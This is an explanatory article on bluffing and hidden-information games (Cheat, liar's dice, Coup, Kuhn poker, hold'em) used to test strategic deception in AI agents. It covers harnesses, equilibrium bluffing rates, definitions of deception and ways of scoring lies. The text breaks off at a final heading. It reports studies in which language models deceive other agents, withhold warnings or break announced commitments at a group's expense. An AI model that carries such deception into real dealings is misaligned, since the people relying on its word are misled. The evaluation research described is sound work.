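# Bluffing and hidden-information games as tests of strategic deception in AI agents, and how far their results can be trusted

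## What is a bluff-or-call game, and how is an AI agent tested in one?

In the card game Cheat, players take turns laying cards face down on a pile and announcing what the cards are, and they may lie. Suppose a player has to discard sevens but has none, so the player lays down a king and says "one seven". If the opponent lets this pass, play goes on and nobody sees the card. If the opponent challenges, the player has to turn the card over and, since it is a king, pick up the whole pile. If the card had been a seven, the challenger would have picked up the pile instead.

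In a bluff-or-call game, one player makes a claim or bet about secret information, and another chooses to accept or challenge it. Hidden information, such as a face-down king, affects the outcome but is visible to only some of the players. Chess has none, because both players see the whole board. A bluff is a claim or bet that presents what a player holds as stronger than, or different from, what it is. A call is the opponent's challenge. In poker, where the claim is a bet, a player calls by matching the bet so that the cards can eventually be revealed. Researchers have AI agents (programs that choose their own moves) play these games to see whether, and how well, the agents mislead others.

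The usual score is the win rate, which in most of these games is the share of games won. In poker it is the average amount won per hand, because pots differ greatly in size and a player can win most hands while losing money overall.

### The games

**Cheat.** Pagat's *Cheat / Bullshit / I Doubt It*, a page from a reference site for card games, gives the standard rules. Two to ten players share out the whole pack. The first player is supposed to discard aces, the next twos, and so on through kings, then back to aces. The secret is which cards the player put on the pile, the claim is their rank, and a challenge exposes only the cards from the latest turn. The first player to run out of cards and survive any challenge to the last play wins. Players must discard at least one card each turn, so a player without the required rank must lie.

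AI researchers often call this game Bluff, and they adjust its rules. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026), a study of when a language model settles on a lie, uses a two-player version in which a player can choose to lay down no cards. Players therefore always have an honest move, which makes a lie more informative than under the standard rules. The card mode of the 2024 video game Liar's Bar works like Bluff, except that everyone must claim the same rank (ace, king or queen), which is set for the table.

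In liar's dice, each player rolls five dice under a cup and looks only at their own. A bid of "four fives" is a claim that at least four dice, counting everyone's, show a five. The next player either raises the bid or challenges it. After a challenge, all players lift their cups, and whoever was wrong loses a die. The last player with dice wins. In many versions, ones count as any face.

A bid here is a claim about a total that the bidder only partly knows. Suppose there are two players, ones are not wild, and the bidder holds two fours. "Three fours" is true if the opponent's five dice include at least one four, which has probability 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. "Four fours" requires at least two and is true only about 20% of the time. So a player can make a false bid in good faith, which can happen in Cheat only if the player misreads the cards.

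**Liar's Poker** is a close relative that Wall Street traders played with the serial numbers on dollar bills. Each player's digits are secret, and a bid claims a minimum count of one digit across all hands. Bidding stops only when every other player has challenged, but the bidder may then make one higher bid, called a "rebid", before the count. A player can bid on twos, draw the challenges, and then switch to another digit, leaving the others unsure whether the player held any twos. When the players reveal their digits, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid was true and pays one unit to each if it was not. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program for the game and matched it against veteran traders and language models. Most of the play used a small version with three digits per player, each from 1 to 3.

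In **Coup**, the deck has five roles with three copies of each, and every player starts with two face-down cards and two coins. A player may take any role's action whether or not they hold the card. Claiming the Duke earns three coins, for instance, while the safe action that needs no role earns one. A player who claims the Assassin can pay three coins to attack an opponent's card, which the opponent can block by claiming the Contessa. Anyone may challenge an action or a block, and the challenged player must show the matching card. If they can, the challenger loses a card, and the player swaps the exposed card for a new one from the deck. If they cannot, they lose a card. The last player with a card wins. A lie that nobody challenges carries no penalty, and the other players may never learn of it.

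In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards. Before any play, one player posts a small forced bet, the small blind, and the other posts the big blind, which is twice as large. Without these bets there would be no pot to compete for (Silver Bulletin, *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*). The players bet once on their private cards, then again after the dealer turns up three shared cards, after a fourth, and after a fifth. At each point a player can fold (give up the pot), check (pass without betting), bet, call or raise, and "no-limit" means a bet can be as large as the player's whole stack. If neither folds, both show their cards and the better five-card hand wins.

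A large poker bet suggests strong cards, but it contains no explicit statement that a referee could mark as false. A call doesn't always settle at once whether the bettor was bluffing, because a call in an early round only keeps the hand going. If the opponent folds, the bettor's cards stay secret. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) trained agents to lie and then suppressed the lying. They preferred Coup to poker partly because it is unambiguous in Coup whether a player has lied.

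Poker results are usually measured in big blinds won per 100 hands, or bb/100. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional at around 5 bb/100. With the benchmark's blinds of 50 and 100 chips, that is an average profit of five chips per hand from a stack of 20,000. An agent that gave up every hand it could, and so lost only its forced bets, scored about −65 bb/100 against the benchmark's poker program.

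### Games of talk

Werewolf, which researchers also use to study deception, is a different kind of game, called a secret-role game. A few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. The villagers win by voting out the werewolves before the werewolves equal them in number. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a version for language models that is played entirely in natural language, with players accusing, defending themselves and making up alibis in their own words.

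In a game where the group votes suspects out, no move corresponds to a call, because the group cannot make a speaker turn over a card to prove one particular sentence. Success also depends on persuading several listeners at once, and players win or lose as a team. In a bluff-or-call game, the rules fix in advance what a player can claim, and often the player chooses only whether the claim will be true.

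### How a language model takes a seat

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. To play cards, it needs another program, called a harness, that shows it the state of the game, prompts it for a move and handles illegal replies. The harness connects the model to a game engine, which deals the cards and applies the rules.

In a sample turn from Merrill and Srivastava, the harness sends the model the rules, a summary of the last four turns, the model's hand (4, 4, 7, 9 and 11), the opponent's card count (eight), the size of the pile (zero) and the required rank (5). The model replies in a fixed format with the positions of the cards it wants to play. Since it has no fives, it can either play nothing or lie. It can lie without writing a false sentence, because the engine attaches the claim "fives" to whatever cards the model picks.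 The opponent then receives its own hand and the claim, but not the cards behind it, and answers "Challenge" or "Pass". The engine checks the cards if there is a challenge, moves the pile and swaps the roles.

Provost and colleagues' poker harness follows the same pattern with more detail. The model receives its cards, the shared cards, the pot, the betting so far and a list of legal actions with the minimum and maximum raise. The opponent's cards are shown as a blank. The model returns an action, an amount if needed, and a one- or two-sentence reason. The prompt also tells the model that it is an expert player and that its only goal is to maximise its expected winnings, so the test concerns how well a model plays when told to win.

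Some choices in the harness can change what a test measures, including how much memory the model has of earlier play. Dewey and colleagues told the model the outcome of each round before dealing the next, and started afresh after every 100 rounds. The poker prompt of Provost and colleagues includes only the history of the current hand. Without a record of earlier hands, a model cannot work out how often its opponent bluffs. *Poker Arena*, a tournament platform for language models, provides the most memory of the three, with separate memories for the hand, the session and earlier sessions.

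Errors can also affect the results. In at least one poker tournament between language models, the harness turns a late or invalid reply into a fold, so an agent can lose chips through a formatting fault as well as a poor decision. Models also misread their cards. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3, their best performer, mistook its own hand in about 2% of cases, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. GPT-4 once announced five of a kind on a board with three fives. An agent that misreads its hand can misrepresent it without trying to mislead anyone. Readers can't distinguish such an error from deliberate deception using the log of moves alone, which is a good reason to keep the model's stated reasoning as well.

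### Why evaluators use these games

Games are useful for testing deception mainly because the engine records every hidden card, so a program can compare each claim with the truth. In ordinary conversation, a person has to judge whether a statement was deceptive, and people are unreliable at this. Merrill and Srivastava mark a play as deceptive exactly when at least one face-down card differs from the claimed rank. Rules of this kind let them label more than 94 million sampled continuations of model reasoning across Bluff and four other settings, far too many for human readers to label. Whether a false claim in a game counts as "deception" depends on the definition. The record is also less decisive in liar's dice and poker than in Cheat and Coup, for the reasons above.

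These games also give an agent a reason to lie. Keane and colleagues point out that the standard practice environments for learning agents are poorly suited to studying lying, whereas Coup gives players several chances to misrepresent their cards on every turn and punishes only the lies that opponents catch. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of how readily agents deceive one another, likewise calls games with hidden information a natural setting for strategic communication. But when the rules reward lying, a lie is weak evidence about what the agent would do where lying is not rewarded.

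A successful lie in a game harms nobody outside it, and Kelly presents Werewolf as a way to probe models for deception without the stakes of real-world use. Another reason for using games has little to do with deception. Fixed sets of test questions become less useful as models approach full marks, and Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives this as a reason to move to head-to-head games. Vals AI, whose *Poker Agent* test had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, adds that it is hard to fake a good result in live play, since a model cannot have memorised the answers during training.

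### From poker programs to language models

For most of the history of this research, specialised programs played these games. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in work published in 2018, and Pluribus extended the result to six players in 2019. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) traces both to a method that simulates many hands and shifts a strategy towards the actions it should have taken more often. Both programs could only play poker. Cicero, which Meta's researchers published in 2022, combined a language model with a strategic planner and reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. From 2023 researchers began to test general-purpose language models as players. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), which compares deception by models and humans, cites O'Gara's text game *Hoodwinked* and a Werewolf study by Xu and colleagues among the early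 experiments. *PokerBench* (2025) tested and trained models on a bank of solved poker situations, and in February 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle added live poker and Werewolf to their public Game Arena. Language models have improved quickly at poker. Against the same poker program, Provost and colleagues measured a loss of 136 bb/100 for GPT-4 and 16 bb/100 for GPT-5.3, two years and nine months apart. By May 2026, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) had given a language model playing rules written by human experts, which let it compete with specialised systems without any training on the game.

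## Why does good play require bluffing?

A poker player who bets only with strong cards earns little from them once the opponent learns to fold to every bet. Occasional bluffs, or bets with weak cards, give the opponent a reason to call. How often a player should bluff depends on the stakes, and in a small enough game the exact frequency can be calculated. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Harold Kuhn reduced poker to three cards and found every optimal strategy for both players. Researchers still test their methods on this game, now called Kuhn poker, because its optimal strategies are known.

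### The rules of Kuhn poker

The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player either checks, which ends the hand, or bets one chip, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player wins or loses two chips when someone calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

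A player holding the king should always call a bet, and a player holding the jack never should, because the jack cannot win. A player with the queen should not bet, because an opponent with the king will call and one with the jack will fold, so the bet risks an extra chip with no chance of winning one. The hard decisions are whether to bluff with a jack, whether to call with a queen, and whether the first player should bet with a king or check in the hope that the opponent will bluff.

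### How often to bluff and how often to call

Suppose the first player checks a queen and the second player bets. The second player holds a jack or a king, and the deal makes these equally likely. If the first player folds, the ante is gone, for a loss of 1. A call wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. If the second player bets every king and a fraction *b* of jacks, the average result of calling is

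(2*b* − 2) / (1 + *b*).

This equals −1, the result of folding, when *b* is 1/3. The caller pays one chip for a chance at the three already in the pot (two antes and the bet), so a call breaks even if it wins one time in four, which requires one bluff for every three strong bets. If the second player bluffs less often than this, the first player should always fold the queen, and if the second player bluffs more often, the first player should always call. At exactly this ratio, calling and folding give the first player the same expected result, so neither choice can exploit the second player's strategy.

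The same reasoning, applied to the bluffer, gives the calling rate. A second player who checks a jack loses 1 for certain. A bluff wins 1 if the first player folds and loses 2 if the first player calls. With a calling probability of *c*, a bluff earns 1 − 3*c* on average, which equals −1, the same as checking, when *c* is 2/3. So the first player has to call two times in three. Most of those calls come from holding a king, with which the first player always calls. If the first player has checked every card, they need to call with a queen only one time in three.

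These rates make up an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A strategy here is a rule for what to do in every situation. It is a mixed strategy if it leaves some choices to chance, such as betting a jack one time in three. The table gives all the equilibrium strategies, where α can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | First player's opening move | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
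|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet with probability α | Fold | Bet with probability 1/3 | Fold |
| Queen | Check | Call with probability 1/3 + α | Check | Call with probability 1/3 |
| King | Bet with probability 3α | Call | Bet | Call |

The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. The loss is the same for every value of α because, as *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) notes, all equilibria give the same expected profit in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Kuhn suggested that the disadvantage comes from having to act first.

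The first player can choose α because a king earns 7/6 chips on average whether they bet or check. If they bet, an opponent with a queen sometimes calls, and if they check, an opponent with a jack sometimes bluffs. But whatever α they choose, they can bluff with jacks only a third as often as they bet kings.

In the equilibrium at α = 0, the first player never bets, and so never bluffs. The absence of bluffs therefore doesn't by itself show that a player is weak, because it also matters how they play their kings. A first player who bets every king and never a jack loses at least 1/9 of a chip per hand to a well-adapted opponent, twice the equilibrium loss. The player who never bets still conceals their hand, since they check kings and jacks alike. Kuhn called checking a king "underbidding", and noted that every equilibrium strategy for the first player between the two extremes of α includes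 both underbidding and bluffing.

The right amount of bluffing also changes with the size of the bet. The number of bluffs per strong bet is the bet divided by the sum of the pot and the bet, so a bet as large as the pot allows one bluff for every two strong bets. (This assumes, as in Kuhn poker, that the caller beats only bluffs and that the betting then ends.) Kuhn also solved versions with other stakes, which show that good play requires bluffing only when the stakes make it profitable. If the bet is smaller than the ante, both players have to bluff. If it is between one and two antes, only the second player bluffs. At exactly two antes, neither does, and the game is even. A bluff of that size is profitable only if the opponent folds more than half the time, but a first player who checks every hand holds a king, and calls, against half of those bluffs.

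### What it costs never to bluff

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, and the first player can exploit any other (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005, *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*). Suppose the second player stops bluffing but otherwise keeps to the equilibrium strategy. The table below gives the second player's average result for each of the six equally likely deals. In the first two columns of results, the first player uses the equilibrium strategy that never bets. In the last column, the first player has noticed the change and bets every king, checks every other card, and folds queens to a bet.

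| First player's card | Second player's card | Both play the equilibrium | Second player never bluffs | Second player never bluffs and first player adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Jack | King | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | Jack | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | King | +4/3 | +4/3 | +1 |
| King | Jack | −4/3 | −1 | −1 |
| King | Queen | −1 | −1 | −4/3 |
| **Average** | | **+1/18** | **+1/18** | **−1/18** |

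At first the change doesn't affect the second player's expected winnings. The second player gives up the pots that a bluff with a jack would have won from a queen, but saves the same amount by no longer bluffing into a king. The loss comes when the first player adapts by no longer calling with queens, which reduces what the second player wins with kings. The first player also starts betting kings, since checking them no longer invites a bluff, and the second player sometimes calls those bets with a queen and loses. These adaptations turn the second player's expected gain of 1/18 into a loss of 1/18.

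The second player cannot fix this by calling more or less often with queens. If the first player bets every king and a third of their jacks, and folds queens to a bet, they win 1/18 per hand on average against any second player who bets only kings. A second player who bluffs with every jack does worse, losing 1/6 per hand on average to a first player who checks everything and then calls with queens and kings.

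The adapted strategy in the last column is a best response, the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its best response than equilibrium play would. It is 1/9 for the second player who never bluffs, the gap between +1/18 and −1/18, and zero for an equilibrium strategy. By comparison, Reddi and colleagues report an exploitability of 0.4583 chips per hand for choosing moves at random in Kuhn poker. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in a game this small, but usually have to estimate it in a large one.

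### Two kinds of mistake

Provost and colleagues divide mistakes in two-player games into two types. An expected-value mistake is a move that loses chips even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is a move that belongs in the equilibrium but is made too often or too rarely. In their example, rock-paper-scissors, every choice does equally well against an opponent who picks at random, so no expected-value mistake is possible. A player who always picks rock is still making a frequency mistake, and will lose every round to an opponent who notices.

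In Kuhn poker, folding a king is an obvious value error. Opening with a bet when holding a queen is a subtler one, because it loses half a chip on average against the equilibrium second player, while checking loses only a third of a chip. Never bluffing from the second seat is a frequency error, so it loses nothing in the middle column of the results above.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, calculated how simple fixed strategies do against an equilibrium player and against a best response, averaged over the two seats. The "nit" bets and calls only with kings. The "maniac" bets every jack and king when it can, and calls with queens and kings. Their bluffing rates are 0% and 100%, yet both break even against the equilibrium player and lose 0.25 chips per hand to a best response. An evaluator who saw only their results against the equilibrium player would rate them equal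 to each other and to perfect play.

Provost and colleagues note that their benchmark measures only value errors, because its poker program plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponents. They still found signs of frequency errors in how the language models played. After an opening raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best hands and called with nearly everything else, so an observant opponent could tell from the second raise that its hand was strong. The models also mixed their actions much less than the program did. A model that always makes the same choice with the same cards can't easily follow a strategy that requires bluffing one time in three.

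In *Skill Issue* (2026), which tested language models on Kuhn poker in several languages, the model Gemma made both kinds of mistake. It bet with kings at least 92% of the time but bluffed at most 2.4% of the time, which the paper calls conservative and not necessarily optimal. Because Gemma bet its kings, it was not playing the equilibrium in which the first player never bets, and an adaptive opponent could have profited by folding queens to its bets. Gemma also bet with queens between 42% and 63% of the time, depending on the language. That looks like the more basic mistake, because opening the betting with a queen loses chips even to an opponent who never adapts.

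### The best bluffing rate depends on the opponent

Equilibrium play is safe, but it doesn't win as much as possible from a weak opponent. When the second player holds a jack and the first player checks, bluffing is worth 2 − 3*c* chips more than checking, where *c* is again the chance of a call. This difference ranges from a gain of two chips against an opponent who never calls to a loss of one chip against an opponent who always calls. Bluffing breaks even when the opponent calls 2/3 of the time, so the player should always bluff if the opponent calls less often than that and never bluff if the opponent calls more often.

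Hoehn and colleagues mapped the first player's best response to every sensible strategy for the second player. The first player should bluff with jacks if the second player calls with queens less than a third of the time, and call with queens if the second player bluffs with jacks more than a third of the time. The first player should bet with kings if the second player calls with queens more often than they bluff with jacks, and otherwise check. These rules divide the second player's possible strategies into six regions, each with a different best response. The regions meet at the equilibrium, so a small change in the second player's strategy near that point can switch the best bluffing rate from 0% to 100%.

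Adapting to an opponent can win much more than equilibrium play. An opponent who folds every hand, even with a king, loses one chip per hand to a player who always bets. In Murgoci and colleagues' calculations, the equilibrium player wins only 0.14 chips per hand from the same opponent, because it still checks most of its weak cards.

To adapt, though, a player has to find out what the opponent does. Murgoci and colleagues trained an agent that could look back over earlier hands, and it won about 0.38 chips per hand from a group of seven flawed opponents. When they hid the earlier hands, its winnings fell to 0.09, close to the 0.08 that equilibrium play earns from that group. Learning also takes many hands. One of Hoehn and colleagues' methods needed about 200 to come close to the maximum against a fixed opponent, and several hundred against most others. They suggest starting with an equilibrium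 strategy and switching after learning enough about the opponent.

A raw bluffing rate is therefore a poor measure of skill. An agent may never bluff because it acts first and is following one of the equilibria, because it is too cautious, or because it has correctly adapted to an opponent who calls every bet. Bluffing at every opportunity can be a serious error or the best response to an opponent who folds too often. To judge the rate, an evaluator needs to know the agent's place in the betting order, the size of the bets, how the agent plays its strong cards and how often its opponents call.

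The bluffing rate is also a poor measure of honesty. An agent that stops bluffing because its opponent keeps calling does so to protect its profit, and would start again if the opponent began to fold. An agent that never bluffs may still mislead its opponent by playing a king as if it were a weaker card. If one model bluffs more than another, it may be more willing to mislead, but it may equally be better at arithmetic or have more timid opponents.

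### Three or more players

Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) explain in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* that in a two-player game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats will at least break even on average, whatever the opponent does. With a third player, equilibria still exist but no longer guarantee this.

Three-player Kuhn poker adds an ace to the deck and keeps the single bet of one chip. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a large family of equilibria for this game. In all of them, the first player opens with a check and the second player loses 1/48 of a chip per hand. The second player can choose how often to bluff with the two weakest cards, and these bluffs move chips from the first player to the third. The first player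 loses 1/48 of a chip per hand if the second player never makes these bluffs, and 1/32 if the second player makes them as often as the family allows. The second player's bluffs can therefore increase the first player's losses even though the first player makes no mistake and the second player gains nothing.

Players can also do worse because they have picked different equilibria, since the rules don't specify which one to use. In one example from Szafron and colleagues, each player follows a strategy from the family, but the strategies come from different equilibria, and the second player loses 1/32 instead of 1/48.

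Equilibrium strategies can still do well in practice. Ganzfried and colleagues entered one in a three-player Kuhn poker tournament against ten agents from a class project, and it finished first with about 281,000 chips, ahead of the runner-up's 254,000. They chose an equilibrium that earlier work had identified as robust, and they caution that the result comes from one small game. The strategy might also have lost to a different group of opponents.

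Coup, Cheat and liar's dice often have more than two players, and Vals AI's poker test seats ten. With three or more players, no bluffing rate is safe against every combination of opponents, and a bluff between two other players can change an agent's score.

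## When does a bluff count as deception, and how can it be scored?

Philosophers traditionally define deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to believe something that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out this definition and several rivals, one of which adds that the belief must rest on evidence the deceiver has produced. Under that rival definition, drugging someone into believing in vampires would not count. Together, these conditions require a misleading signal, an intention to cause a false belief, and a resulting false belief.

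A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, usually made so that the listener will believe it, and it remains a lie even if the listener doesn't. Deception requires that someone is misled, but it doesn't require a statement, so a householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) draws a similar distinction for strategic settings, where both can occur in equilibrium. It classifies a message as a lie by its accepted meaning and as deceptive by how the audience interprets it.

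### Four test cases

Suppose a Cheat player holds a seven but lays down a king and says "one seven". The claim has an accepted meaning and the player knows it is false, so it is a lie. It deceives only if the opponent believes it. If the opponent challenges, the attempt has failed. If the opponent passes, we can't tell from the log whether they believed the claim, because an opponent who suspects a lie may still pass to avoid the risk of picking up the pile after a wrong challenge.

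A poker bet has no accepted meaning that could be false, so a player cannot lie by betting, but a bet can still mislead. In Kuhn poker, a first player who checks with a queen knows that the opponent is equally likely to hold a jack or a king. An equilibrium opponent bets every king and a third of their jacks, so after a bet the chance of a king rises to 3/4. If the card is a jack, the bet has moved the first player's estimate away from the truth. If the opponent instead bets every jack as well as every king, and the first player knows it, the chance of a king stays at 1/2 and the bluff misleads nobody. How much a bluff can mislead therefore depends on how the bettor plays other hands and on what the other player knows about that.

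The bettor may also be a program that looks up a probability in a table and has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. For such cases, *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) defines deception by behaviour instead of mental states. An agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the agent doesn't believe it. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls this kind of belief "belief as acceptance" and notes that it assumes nothing about what goes on in a machine's mind.

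*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). At equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller therefore earns 2 by defending but would earn only 1 by retreating.

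When the signaller is weak, this counts as deception:

- The opponent believes the signaller is strong, because it holds back, as it would if it saw strength, and would attack if it saw weakness.
- The signaller intends to prevent the attack. If the opponent were certain to hold back anyway, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3.
- The signaller doesn't believe it is strong, because it would defend in either case.

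The least convincing part of the definition is the opponent's "false belief". An opponent who sees a defence and puts the chance of strength at 90% is exactly right, and holding back is its best move. Yet the definition counts this well-judged gamble as a false belief if it happens to lose. It also treats a Kuhn poker player who folds a queen to a jack as falsely believing that the opponent has a king, even if the player knows the odds perfectly.

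The intention test is also hard to apply to Kuhn poker. Under the test, an agent intends the outcomes that give it reason to choose its strategy over an alternative. At equilibrium, the second player earns the same by bluffing with a jack as by checking it, so it is hard to say what a program is trying to achieve when it bluffs. If the opponent folds too often, bluffing earns more than checking, and the program is clearly bluffing to make the opponent fold.

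The most useful term for a program that plays an equilibrium strategy may be "functional deception", which comes from the study of animal behaviour. *Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2020), a survey, defines it as a signal that misleads others into acting wrongly, and separates it from intentional deception, which beliefs and desires guide. The program's bluffs can be functional deception whether or not the program has any beliefs.

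The last case is the forced lie. Under the standard rules of Cheat, a player without the required rank must make a false claim. Some philosophers hold that only a freely made statement can be a lie, and others that a coerced statement is not a real assertion. On either view, the forced claim is arguably not a lie. It can still deceive, because the player wants the opponent to believe it, and if the opponent does, the player has deliberately caused a false belief. A claim of "one seven" can't deceive an opponent who holds all four sevens, whatever the player intended. Even when a forced claim does deceive, it doesn't show whether the player would have chosen to lie.

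### Do the rules excuse a bluff?

Poker players know that their opponents may bluff, and many accounts of lying excuse bluffing for that reason. On one account, lying is essentially inviting someone's trust and then betraying it. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has consented to hear untruths. The philosopher Thomas Carson gives the example of two cynical negotiators who each misstate their final price and know that the other is doing the same. Neither guarantees that the figure is true, so neither lies on Carson's account. If bluffing is like this, a high bluffing rate is not evidence of dishonesty.

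This is a strong objection to calling bluffs lies but a weaker one to calling them deception, because the traditional definition of deception doesn't mention trust. A player who folds the best hand because of a bluff has a false belief that the bluffer meant to cause, even though the player never trusted the bluffer. *The Moral Poker Face* treats bluffing as a type of deception that some games permit or even require. It adds that players know bluffing is part of the game, while people in everyday life have no such shared understanding. This difference limits what an evaluator can infer from play, since an agent that bluffs at poker, where everyone expects it, may be truthful with someone who relies on its word.

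Game play can show an agent's capability, meaning what it can do when instructed or rewarded to do it. An agent that bluffs well has shown that it can misrepresent private information at the right moments and act consistently afterwards. But because the game rewards bluffing, its bluffs are poor evidence of propensity, meaning what it does when left to choose. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) makes a similar criticism of studies based on secret-role games. In those studies, the agents that deceive are the ones the experimenters assigned to do so, which leaves open whether an agent in an honest role would deceive for its own benefit.

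A test of an agent's propensity to deceive has to make honesty a reasonable choice. In *Four Bridges*, four agents choose among four rooms, three of which have food and one of which costs a point. One agent knows which room to avoid. Nobody tells it to deceive, and it can reach the top score either by keeping quiet or by warning the others and arranging to have a food room to itself. Eight models in the informed role behaved deceptively in 73% of runs overall, with rates ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three other models.

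Those figures depend on a broad definition of deception that includes leaving others uninformed. Grok 4.6 was one of the three models at 100%, but in 69% of its runs it only stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the bad room. Only one of 392 runs fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. The separate categories are more informative than the total because a reader who counts only false statements as deception would draw a very different conclusion from the same runs.

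### Counting lies in the log

The simplest measure is to label each claim true or false from the game log, as Merrill and Srivastava do by checking the face-down cards against the claimed rank. This leaves no disputed cases, but it shows only whether the claim was false. A misread card counts as a lie, and the score is the same whether or not the opponent believed the claim. The label also misses deception by true statements, such as when a player makes an honest play look like a lie so that the opponent will challenge it and pick up the pile. Poker has no such label, so an evaluator has to decide how weak a hand must be for a bet to count as a bluff.

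A raw count of lies can also be misleading because some lies are forced. Under the standard rules of Cheat, for example, a player who holds no card of the required rank has to lie. A better measure counts only free lies, those told when an honest move was legal, and divides them by the number of turns on which an honest move was legal.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns without the required rank (all forced lies) | 60 | 20 |
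| Turns with the required rank | 40 | 80 |
| Lies on those turns | 4 | 32 |
| **All lies, as a share of all turns** | **64%** | **52%** |
| **Free lies, as a share of turns with an honest move** | **10%** | **40%** |

A tells more lies in total, but B lies four times as often when it could tell the truth. The two measures can easily disagree like this because a player with fewer cards is more likely to lack the required rank and have to lie. A random hand of six cards has none of a given rank about 60% of the time, compared with about 19% for a hand of seventeen. So A may have more forced lies because it is winning, and B fewer because opponents keep catching it and making it pick up the pile.

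This correction matters less in some other games. In Coup, a player can always take a safe action that needs no role, and in poker, a player without a strong hand can always check or fold, so every lie or bluff is voluntary. Merrill and Srivastava's version of Cheat has no forced lies either, since a player may choose not to lay down any cards.

However, a legal honest move can still put a player at a disadvantage, because a player who lays down no cards gets no closer to emptying their hand. An agent that lies only when it lacks the rank, and would have to give up a turn to be honest, is behaving differently from one that lies while holding the right card. An evaluator should report these two kinds of free lie separately.

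Shi takes this idea further by sorting opportunities according to who would gain. Nine language models played six one-shot games, including one where players choose how much to pay into a shared fund. Each model saw an announcement of what every player, itself included, would do, and then chose its own action in private. The models departed from the announcement 56.6% of the time on average. They made departures that could benefit themselves without harming the group in 72.9% of the cases where one was available, compared with 38.4% for departures that could benefit themselves at the group's expense. In some of the games every profitable departure harms the group, so the overall rate depends on the choice of games as well as the models.

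### Measuring the effect on the opponent

Another measure is how often an agent's bluffs succeed, meaning that the opponent folds or lets a false claim pass. This is closer to how philosophers define deception, since they require it to work. But the success rate depends as much on the opponent as on the bluffer. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player can bluff by betting a jack after the first player checks. If the first player checks every card, the same bluff succeeds one time in three when that player follows an equilibrium strategy, one time in two when they call only with kings, and every time when they always fold.

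The success rate also rewards caution. An agent that bluffs once in a hundred hands, when a fold is almost certain, can have a perfect record. To interpret a bluffing score such as *Poker Arena*'s, readers need to know who the agent's opponents were and how often it bluffed.

An evaluator can instead ask the opponent, before and after a claim, how likely it thinks each possible hand is. Of these measures, only this one is aimed at the false belief. In the Kuhn example, an opponent with a queen who reasons correctly would report a 50% chance of a king before an equilibrium player's bet and 75% after it. The change is the same whether the bettor has a king or a jack, so the evaluator must compare the answers with the hidden card.

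Averaging over all bets would also hide the deception. Three-quarters of the bets come from a king, and after these the probability the opponent assigns to the true card rises from 50% to 75%. After the rest, which are bluffs, it falls to 25%. The average after a bet is 62.5%, so the opponent is better informed on average even though one bet in four misleads them. An evaluator should therefore look at the bluffs separately.

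An agent's stated beliefs may also be a poor guide to what it will do. In repeated games, Shi found that the trust scores language models reported didn't predict whether they or their partners would keep their commitments. Asking an opponent what it believes may itself make it more suspicious.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* points out that an evaluator can test an AI agent's beliefs, in the behavioural sense, by changing its input and watching whether its behaviour changes. In poker, that could mean replaying a hand with the bluffer's cards face up. If the opponent folded the first time but now calls, its fold depended on not knowing the cards. If the opponent randomises its actions, the evaluator would need to replay the hand many times. Like the behavioural definition, the test also can't distinguish a player who was fooled from one who knew the odds and was unlucky.

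### Reading the reasoning

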